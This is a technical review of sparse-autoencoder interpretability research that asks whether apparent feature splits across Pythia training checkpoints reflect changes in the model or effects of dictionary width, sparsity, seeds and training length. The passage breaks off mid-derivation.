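# Do Features Split During Training? Separating Changes in the Model from Effects of Sparse Autoencoder Size

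## Features, dictionaries and the two ways a feature can appear to split

Feature splitting is a pattern in the sparse dictionaries that researchers use to study the inside of a neural network. One dictionary has a single unit for a broad concept, and another has several units for narrower versions of it. For example, one dictionary may have a unit that responds to all punctuation, while another has separate units for commas and question marks. Researchers first described the pattern by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same finished language model. It also appears when they compare dictionaries for one model at different stages of its training. In that case, the model itself may have learned to distinguish commas from question marks, but the pattern alone cannot establish this.

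### Activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small public model used throughout this literature. Single entries are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

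Researchers therefore look at directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the activation vector as a sum of directions, one for each property of the input that the model represents, scaled by how strongly that property is present. These properties are called features. A feature can depend on the text in a very complicated way, since only the last step, from feature values to vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they use a provisional definition.

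A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of English presumably needs to represent more than 768 features. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. There is little interference if most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some overlap. How well features can be recovered also depends on the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this theory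 by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all the variation in both, while every linear readout misses at least half of each.

Researchers know the features of a toy network in advance, but they have to estimate the features of a trained language model.

### Sparse autoencoders

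The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write out the standard form. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $n$ units, or latents, the encoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

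and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per latent. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each latent is either zero (off) or positive (on). Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is on. The width of the dictionary, $n$, is usually many times larger than $d$. For example, a dictionary for Pythia-160M with 64 latents per dimension has 49,152 latents.

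Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other, the L1 penalty, sums the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. But the SAE could halve every entry of $z$ and double every decoder column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the two standard ways to prevent this, which are to fix every decoder column at length one or to multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

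Gao and colleagues prefer to enforce sparsity with TopK, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone, which avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking the active latents toward zero. TopK also fixes the number of active latents at $k$ regardless of the scale of the activations, which matters for comparisons across training. With an L1 penalty, if a model's activations double in length between two stages, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only twofold, so the same $\lambda$ enforces less sparsity unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

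Neither version of the loss refers to the model's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses one symbol for the unknown vectors that make up the network's activations and another for the vectors in the learned dictionary. Much of the literature calls both "features", but here "feature" is used only for the model's vectors and "latent" for the dictionary's, because the difficulty is telling which of them has split. The hope is that every feature has a closely matching latent, but the training objective rewards only accurate reconstructions that use few latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but would reveal no structure.

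### Parents, children and punctuation

The punctuation example comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025). Punctuation and comma form a hierarchy as *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines it, in which the comma feature is a child of the punctuation feature if the punctuation feature is active whenever the comma feature is.

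For latents, researchers can only check this on data. A common test measures how often the supposed parent fires on tokens where the supposed child fires. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tree SAE* that a high rate is necessary but not enough. One of their latents responds to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but the test assigned it a child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fires very weakly on those words. A latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens passes as the parent of almost anything. Cao and colleagues therefore also require that the decoder directions of parent and child both point toward the child's concept.

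Suppose that a model adds a direction $p$ to the activation of every punctuation mark, a further direction $c$ if the mark is a comma, and $q$ if it is a question mark. A dictionary can have separate latents for $p$, $c$ and $q$, in which case two latents are active on every comma. Or it can have one latent for $p + c$ and another for $p + q$, with only one active at a time and none for punctuation in general. Bussmann and colleagues stress that the second dictionary still contains the punctuation direction, as part of each narrow latent. So if a punctuation latent disappears from one dictionary to the next, the model may well still have its punctuation feature.

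### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Most developers release only the final weights, so a lot of work on training relies on Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for this kind of study (*Pythia*, 2023). They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on a large public collection of English text (the Pile) and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. For each model they released 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Within each version of the data, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers can use the released tools to find exactly which text went into each step. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how attention comes to handle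 ambiguous words, uses Pythia for much the same reasons. It covers all 154 checkpoints of a smaller model in the family, with 14 million parameters.

Studies with sparse dictionaries usually examine only some of a model's checkpoints, because each added checkpoint requires more dictionary training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used seven, with gaps of up to 40,000 steps. Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so a 40,000-step gap leaves about 84 billion tokens of training unexamined. The models are also small and date from 2023, so the findings may not apply to much larger ones.

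### Two axes

The punctuation latent can give way to comma and question mark latents along two different axes.

A feature can appear to split when the model stays fixed and the dictionary gets wider. A narrow dictionary fitted to the model's activations contains the punctuation latent, and a wider one contains the two specific latents. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so the model cannot have learned anything in between. This is width splitting, which Bricken and colleagues named "feature splitting". Changing the sparsity setting can have a similar effect.

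A feature can also appear to split between checkpoints when the dictionary width stays fixed. For example, the punctuation latent might come from a dictionary for step 10,000, and the comma and question mark latents from an equally wide dictionary for step 80,000. The researcher then has to link latents across the two checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues train an independent SAE at each checkpoint and pair latents that fire on the same tokens. Xu and colleagues start each SAE from the weights of the one before. Ge and colleagues fit a crosscoder, a single dictionary whose latents all the checkpoints share. With any of these methods, a feature appears to split when one early latent corresponds to several narrower later ones.

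At a fixed width, the dictionary can still affect the comparison between checkpoints. Its training allocates a limited number of latents across whatever the activations contain at each checkpoint, and when those contents change, the best allocation can change too.

### What an apparent split between checkpoints can mean

The model may have learned the distinction. At step 10,000 it represented both marks only as punctuation, and by step 80,000 training had added $c$ and $q$. This is refinement in training, which is what most people would mean by saying that a feature split. Commas and question marks are a slightly awkward example. Every token has its own embedding vector, which starts out random, so some trace of the difference is probably present even at step 0. Distinctions that depend on context, such as between a comma in a list and a comma that closes a clause, are cleaner examples because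 an early model can lack them altogether.

It is also possible that $c$ and $q$ existed at step 10,000 but were short. When a dictionary has few latents to spare, leaving out a weak component adds only a small error. The loss squares that error, so leaving out a component adds four times as much to the loss once its length doubles. When the component is long enough, a comma latent lowers the loss more than whatever it replaces. In this case the model did change, because $c$ and $q$ grew, but the step at which the split appears also depends on the dictionary's width. A wider dictionary would have shown it sooner.

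The model's representation of punctuation may not have changed. If the model comes to represent some unrelated material more weakly, the latents that described it become available, and one of them may come to represent commas. Conversely, new material elsewhere can take up latents, so that commas and question marks share one latent, a case of what the literature calls hedging.

Absorption can also make a feature appear to split. For example, a punctuation latent stops firing on commas because a comma latent now carries both $p$ and $c$. Compared with the earlier dictionary, the broad feature seems to have narrowed and a specialized one seems to have replaced it on commas, but the model still represents every comma as punctuation.

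The two dictionaries may also differ by chance. SAE training begins from random weights, so two runs on identical activations may not arrive at the same latents. We should therefore expect some disagreement between checkpoints even if the model has stopped changing. The seed baseline, which is the disagreement between dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point, can show how much to expect. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) measures such differences by pairing the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counting a latent as "shared" if its partner is similar enough and as an "orphan" if not. Stecher and colleagues similarly distinguish a latent that has been broad since step 1,000 from one that is broad at the end because of noise in SAE training.

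A single split could involve three of these explanations at once. Bricken and colleagues noted this ambiguity when the method was new. They compared dictionaries for two models trained from different random seeds and wrote that poorly matched latents might reflect different splittings in the dictionaries or different true features in the models. Comparing two checkpoints of one model raises the same problem, except that the apparent split is also assigned to a period of training.

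The answer matters because it affects when we conclude that the model learned a distinction. Suppose a researcher reports that Pythia learned to tell commas from question marks between steps 10,000 and 80,000. Because Pythia's training order is public, the researcher could then search the roughly 147 billion tokens the model read in that interval for whatever taught it the difference, or look for an ability that improved at the same time. If the distinction was already there at step 10,000, both searches would cover the wrong period. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, can also misdate a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) observes that dating a concept with probes assumes that a change in the probe's score reflects a change in what the model has acquired. A model also may not use everything that its activations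 represent, so *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) ties each of its claims to a particular checkpoint and tests it by intervening on the model.

An easy check for the punctuation example is to fit a wider dictionary to the checkpoint at step 10,000. If it contains clear comma and question mark latents that reappear across random seeds, the model had already learned the distinction by that step. If it contains none, the result is inconclusive, because a still wider dictionary might contain them.

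## Changing the dictionary while the model stays fixed

Since 2023, researchers have compared different dictionaries for the same finished model, mainly by varying their width. Because the model is fixed, any split must come from the dictionary. In several experiments, the sparsity setting or the length of SAE training changed along with the width, so identifying which of these caused a split takes care.

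### The first reports

Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents to a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary has a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The middle one has three. One fires more on letters, another fires more on digits, and the third fires on base64 strings that decode to readable text. The largest dictionary has many more base64 latents.

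At least some of these distinctions are present in the model itself. For example, the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so in a base64 string a second digit token rarely follows the first. The digit latent promotes digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. Similarly, one latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words like "denominator", while a narrower latent in the largest dictionary fires on "the" in machine learning text and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". The small dictionary combined cases that the model already treated differently, so the narrower latents can describe the model correctly even when the dictionary causes the split.

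Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize clusters of those features. They also found that latents at one width both split and merge to produce the latents at the next, so the latents do not form a neat tree.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger production model. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest has one latent for San Francisco, the next has two, and the largest has eleven. Some of the new latents have no apparent parent in the smallest SAE. For example, the two larger SAEs have a group of earthquake latents that resemble no nearby latent in the smallest.

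The dictionaries differed less in size than their nominal widths suggest, because many latents were dead, meaning that they stayed off throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Counting only live latents, the widths were closer to 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million, so the largest SAE was roughly 11 times as wide as the smallest rather than 32 times. All three SAEs had the same L1 penalty, but this does not fix the number of active latents, so the average number may have differed between them, although it was under 300 in each.

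The number of live latents also predicts which concepts get a latent. Templeton and colleagues compared how often the words for a few hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appear in the training data with whether each SAE has a latent for them. In all three SAEs, a concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE, so a missing latent is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

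It is less clear why frequency matters. Common concepts may get latents because the model learned them better, or because they appeared more often in the SAEs' training text. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations because that text closely resembled Sonnet's own training data.

### New information or a finer division

The San Francisco and earthquake latents suggest that a wider dictionary has two kinds of extra latents. Some represent information that the smaller dictionary missed, which lowers the reconstruction error. Others divide what the smaller dictionary already covered more finely, so that one specific latent can replace several general ones, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask distinguished the two kinds by moving latents from one dictionary into another.

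They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Sparsity hardly changed across these widths, with an average of 35 to 44 active latents. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Some latents in the two smallest SAEs match almost exactly, such as one that fires on "with" and has a similarity of 0.99 to its counterpart. But a latent for "make sure" in the 1,536-latent SAE has no close match in the 768-latent SAE, where the most similar latent, for words like "suggest" and "note", reaches only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by about twice as much as the larger one's.

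Bussmann and Leask then added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller SAE, one at a time, and measured the change in its reconstruction error. They divided the latents at a similarity of 0.7, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary.

| Similarity to the closest latent in the 768-latent SAE | Latents | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
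| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding almost any of the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduces its error, and adding all of them reduces it by almost 10%. Adding most of the other latents increases the error, because the smaller SAE already represents their directions and they are then counted twice. Using these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead usually raises the error slightly but reduces the number of active latents, as we would expect if they only divide up what the smaller SAE already represents.

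The 281 exceptions show that the two jobs overlap. In the punctuation example, the small dictionary has a latent along $p$ and the larger one has a comma latent along $p + c$. If $c$ is perpendicular to $p$, the similarity between the two latents is

$$\frac{\lVert p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert p \rVert^2 + \lVert c \rVert^2}},$$

which falls below 0.7 once $c$ is slightly longer than $p$. The comma latent would then count as novel, even though it came from a split. With a shorter $c$, it would count as a reconstruction latent but would still bring in some information about commas that the small dictionary had left out. So the stitching test measures how much a latent adds to a smaller dictionary, which is not quite the same as whether a split produced it. "Novel" also means new to the dictionary, since GPT-2 had the information all along.

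Bussmann and Leask also observed a clear case of splitting. The 768-latent SAE has one latent for weekdays, and the 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for the individual days. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the day latents' directions. The larger dictionary also has some latents that cover several days, so the weekday latent does not simply split into seven.

Another technique, the meta-SAE, breaks down the narrow latents within a single dictionary. A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations, so it approximates each latent's direction using a few more basic ones. Chanin and colleagues describe an example from Bussmann and others, in which a meta-SAE broke down an "Einstein" latent into components such as "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E". This is consistent with the idea that a narrow latent contains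 the direction of a broader feature along with its own. The components are not necessarily features of the model, though, because a meta-SAE has its own width and sparsity setting, and its latents could split too.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues measured both splitting and absorption using the first letter of a word because it is unambiguous, whereas it is hard to say whether a weekday latent should fire on a particular sentence. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations and compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and a range of sparsity settings.

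To detect a split, they let a classifier use one latent for a letter, then two, then three. They counted the letter as split if an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. One of the narrower SAEs has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and going from one latent to two raises the score by about 0.08. Further latents add less than 0.01 each. Such splits are more common in SAEs with fewer active latents. They do little harm to interpretation, because a researcher can easily find both latents and see how they differ.

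Absorption is harder to notice. Another of these SAEs has a latent that fires on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off this second latent sharply reduces the model's preference for the correct letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off, there was almost no effect. The model therefore still represents "short" as starting with "s" and uses this to answer, even though the latent that appears to stand for the letter doesn't fire.

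Their absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts if all the latents for its letter are off but the probe still gets the letter right. One other latent must also point at least slightly along the probe's direction and affect the answer much more than any other latent does. This strict definition excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction.

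The absorption rate rises as width increases and as the number of active latents falls. It varies a lot between letters and shows no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other small models. They also prove, for a simplified case, that absorbing a parent feature reduces the SAE's loss.

An editing experiment is also consistent with the effect of width. Researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter, switched on the latent for a different letter, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The edits worked better with the narrower SAEs than with the wider ones. This would follow if the first-letter latents in a wider dictionary capture less of the model's information about first letters.

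No sparsity setting removed the problem. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while in SAEs with many active latents they caught more words but fired wrongly more often. The best setting was the sparsest one available for a rare letter such as "z" and around 30 to 50 active latents for others. No single latent in any of the SAEs matched the probe for its letter. Chanin and colleagues conclude that tuning an SAE's width and sparsity is not enough to get rid of absorption.

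### Much wider dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that wider dictionaries replace broad latents with narrow ones only temporarily, though these experiments can suggest that this always happens. They assume that a model has a fixed set of underlying features, and predict that growing dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Broad latents may disappear at intermediate widths, but they should return once the dictionary has room for both them and the narrow ones.

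They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so these dictionaries describe texts rather than single tokens. For each model they trained nine TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, doubling the width each time from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents, $k$, was 32 for the four narrowest dictionaries, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two widest.

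Their first measure is persistence. A latent persists if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider dictionary. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persist. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by how they fire instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that fire on more texts persist more often, which fits the theory. Some latents do split, but most at this width stay recognizable as the dictionary grows to 32 times its size.

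Latents can also fail to match for reasons other than a wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues retrained some dictionaries at the same width with a different random seed, and others with $k$ raised to 128.

| Model and width | Persist in all wider dictionaries | Persist when the narrow dictionary has $k$ = 128 | Match at the same width after changing $k$ to 128 | Match at the same width after changing the seed |
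|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemini, 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini, 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 50.3% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron, 512 | 50.6% | 41.0% | 80.1% | not tested |
| Nemotron, 4,096 | 69.4% | 63.6% | 80.2% | not tested |
| Nemotron, 32,768 | 38.9% | 41.5% | 55.5% | not tested |

At a width of 32,768, fewer than half of the Gemini latents persist, but only 54.5% match when nothing except the seed changes. Much of the apparent instability at that width is therefore probably due to chance. At a width of 512, the seed makes little difference, so most of the loss must come from differences in the wider dictionaries. Training data also matters. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on different collections of text for the same model, and these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

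They also tested whether dictionaries recover known parent and child categories. They used three hierarchies: the first letter and first two letters of 200,000 English words, the continents and countries of 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of 123,000 species. For each category, they picked the latent and firing threshold that best identified its members on half of the data, then scored that choice on the other half. Average scores were highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of every hierarchy, including the broadest. The widest Gemini dictionary also contains many hierarchies that nobody labelled in advance, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. It has 114,762 parent-child pairs, according to a test of which latents fire together.

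The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" is the clearest case of a parent that disappears and returns. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent fires.

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

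At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of those words in place of the "a" latent. Peng and colleagues expressed the directions of these latents in terms of the widest dictionary's latents. The "ab" latent was 0.85 times the wide dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The narrow latents thus include the parent's direction, as Chanin and colleagues found for "short". In the widest dictionary, the "ab" latent is almost purely "ab", and the "a" latent again fires on nearly all "a" words. Several other letters show the same progression.

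This example also shows a weakness in matching latents by direction. The "a" latent at a width of 2,048 still points almost entirely along the wide dictionary's "a" direction, so the two would match at a threshold of 0.7, even though the narrower dictionary's latent does not fire on most "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Studies that link latents across checkpoints by decoder direction could therefore miss changes in which inputs a latent fires on.

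### Width or sparsity

In the table above, $k$ rises along with the width, so either could explain the return of the "a" latent. Peng and colleagues checked this by training narrower dictionaries with $k$ = 128, the value used for the widest one, and the fall in recovery disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. A dictionary that can use only 32 latents for a text frees one whenever it uses a single "ab" latent instead of both an "a" latent and an "ab" latent. With 128 available, there is less need to free latents this way.

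But sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. The dictionaries with 512 and 2,048 latents both had $k$ = 32 and differed only in width, yet the parent was intact in the first and mostly gone in the second. The most natural reading is that the split requires both a dictionary wide enough to have separate latents for the children and a $k$ small enough that activating parent and child together uses up latents needed for other features. On this reading, the narrowest dictionary avoids the split because it has no latent available for "ab", and the widest avoids it because its $k$ is large enough to keep both parent and child active.

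The control also has gaps. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with $k$ = 128 at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, but not at 2,048, where the table shows the split. At a width of 512, this setting activates a quarter of the latents on every text, which is hardly sparse. The persistence table also shows that the narrow dictionaries usually matched the wider ones less well with $k$ = 128 than with their original settings. Using the same $k$ at every width is therefore not obviously the fairest comparison. Peng and colleagues take the result as support for raising $k$ and width together.

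An earlier paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also changed width and $k$ together. It trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts and traced how latents split between SAEs. It focused on three dictionaries, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents and $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64 respectively. If a latent splits between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the comparison cannot separate the effect of width from that of $k$.

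The first-letter results are better suited to separating the effects of width and sparsity, because Gemma Scope offers several sparsity settings at each width. Absorption increases with width and with tighter sparsity, which is consistent with both contributing. Chanin and colleagues expect that no combination of width and sparsity will solve the problem, while Peng and colleagues expect that a wide enough dictionary with a suitable $k$ will. The wider Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 65,000 latents, may still be at the stage where parents are missing. A language model's activations at single tokens may also behave differently from embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues name such activations as the natural next test of their theory. They also predict that the narrow San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet share a common component and would separate from it with a weaker sparsity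 penalty, but they did not have SAEs for Sonnet to test this.

### How long the dictionary trains

The widest Gemini dictionary also trained for 2 million steps, compared with 1 million for the others, and Peng and colleagues gave more weight to the part of its loss that revives dead latents. The extra training may explain some of the recovery of the "a" latent.

In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained SAEs for 20,000 steps on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, keeping the model's weights frozen. During training, he scored each latent by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. A latent's score at the start barely predicted its final score, but by step 1,000 the scores had become predictive. The tenth of latents that scored highest at step 1,000 ended with an average of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 for chance. Yang calls this a feature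 lottery because random differences early in training seem to influence which latents end up with a clear meaning.

The rank correlation between the scores at step 1,000 and at the end was only 0.41, so many latents changed rank in between. An SAE stopped early can therefore represent the same activations differently from one trained to the end. This matters if the SAEs for some checkpoints get less training than others or converge more slowly. It could also matter for Xu and colleagues' method, which starts each SAE from the weights of the previous one, because what the SAE learns at the first checkpoint might carry over to all the later ones. Yang did not measure splitting, so the size of any effect on splits is unknown.

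The lottery appeared at every width Yang tried, from 256 to 8,192, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.41. Over the same range, the average part-of-speech score fell from 0.725 to 0.370. Yang warns against reading much into this drop, which is surprising if wider dictionaries have more specific latents. There are only 15 parts of speech, and a small dictionary with coarse latents may fit them more easily. Width was again not the only thing that changed, because he kept the share of active latents at 3%, so the number active grew from about 8 to about 246.

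### From dictionary sweeps to checkpoints

These experiments all hold the activations constant, so they cannot show how often refinement happens during training. The dictionary's width and sparsity setting usually stay the same between checkpoints. When they do, the dictionary could produce an apparent split only if a change in the activations affected it in the way that changing the width or $k$ does when the model is fixed.

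The results on sparsity suggest how this could happen. Suppose a model represents both "starts with a" and "starts with ab" at an early checkpoint, and a typical input activates about 30 features. A dictionary with $k$ = 32 can use separate latents for both. If later training leads the model to represent more about every input, so that 60 features are typically active, the dictionary still has only 32 active latents per input. It can then use one fewer by merging "a" into "ab". This absorption would look like a split, even though the model still represents both features the same way. Whether this accounts for many of the splits that researchers see depends on how the number of active features changes during pretraining, which a sweep over dictionaries for one finished model cannot measure.

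## Why sparse dictionaries split, absorb and merge features

When features occur together, a dictionary can often lower its training loss by learning latents that don't match the model's features. In small cases, we can derive why by hand. Theories differ on what happens in very wide dictionaries. In one, latents keep splitting almost without limit, while in another, the broad latents eventually come back.

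### Absorption with one parent and one child

In the punctuation example, the model adds a direction $p$ for every punctuation mark and a second direction $c$ for commas. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for such a pair, assuming that $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, have length one and always appear at full strength. If we ignore other features, a comma then has the activation vector $p + c$, any other punctuation mark has $p$, and every other token has zero.

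The proof considers a family of dictionaries with two latents, whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Comma | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. As $\delta$ rises, the comma latent includes more of the punctuation direction, and the punctuation latent responds less to commas. Applying the encoder and decoder gives the following values.

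| Token | Punctuation latent | Comma latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$ |
| Other mark | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a comma, the two $\delta$ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The sparsity cost is different. The activations sum to $2 - \delta$ on a comma and to 1 on any other mark. If commas make up a share $\pi_c$ of all tokens and other marks a share $\pi_o$, the average cost is

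$$\pi_c(2 - \delta) + \pi_o.$$

The L1 penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the punctuation latent does not activate on commas and the comma latent's decoder direction is $p + c$. Any L1 penalty, however weak, therefore favors this solution over the one that matches the features. A shortage of latents is not the cause, because the dictionary has one for each feature.

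The proof lets the comma latent's decoder direction grow to a length of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, whereas real SAEs usually fix this length at one or penalize it. Correcting for this makes the sparsity penalty on a comma $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The penalty still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, though the reduction is smaller. Separate latents reach $p + c$ along two sides of a triangle, while the absorbing latent reaches it directly along the third.

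Other assumptions are harder to relax. The proof compares dictionaries within one family and does not establish that the best possible dictionary belongs to it. It also assumes perpendicular directions, no biases and constant feature strengths. If strengths vary, and the punctuation feature has strength $z_p$ on some comma while the comma feature has strength $z_c$, the punctuation latent must supply $z_p - \delta z_c$. A latent cannot be negative, so the reconstruction fails wherever $z_p$ is smaller than $\delta z_c$.

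A TopK dictionary does not penalize activation size, so values of $\delta$ between 0 and 1 give no benefit when both latents stay active on commas. Only full absorption can help, because it frees a latent for another feature on the same input.

### Merging features into one latent

Now suppose the dictionary has only one latent for punctuation. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the direction that minimizes squared error depends on how common commas are. It is about $0.85p + 0.53c$ if half of all punctuation marks are commas, and about $0.99p + 0.11c$ if a tenth are. The latent fires on all punctuation, but its reconstruction includes too much of $c$ on question marks and too little on commas.

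In this example of hedging, the latent looks like a punctuation latent, but its direction includes some of the comma feature because the two features occur together. As commas become more frequent, the direction shifts toward the comma feature, while the same tokens still activate the latent.

Peng and colleagues describe a real latent, from their Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, that mixes more loosely related features. It fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on geometric transformations. It also fires on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (characters in the Transformers films). Their widest dictionary has separate latents for these meanings.

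Making a dictionary wider may not be enough to stop it from mixing features. Shi and colleagues report in their survey that allowing too few active latents also encourages mixtures of correlated features. Allowing too many permits other poor mixtures.

A sparsity penalty can cause merging even when latents are plentiful. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared latent becomes cheaper than several specific ones. They consider a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, with a common direction $v$ of length one. Each child adds $v + \alpha r_i$ to the activation vector, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other and $\alpha$ is the size of the part specific to that child. If $k$ children are active at once, the vector is

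$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i.$$

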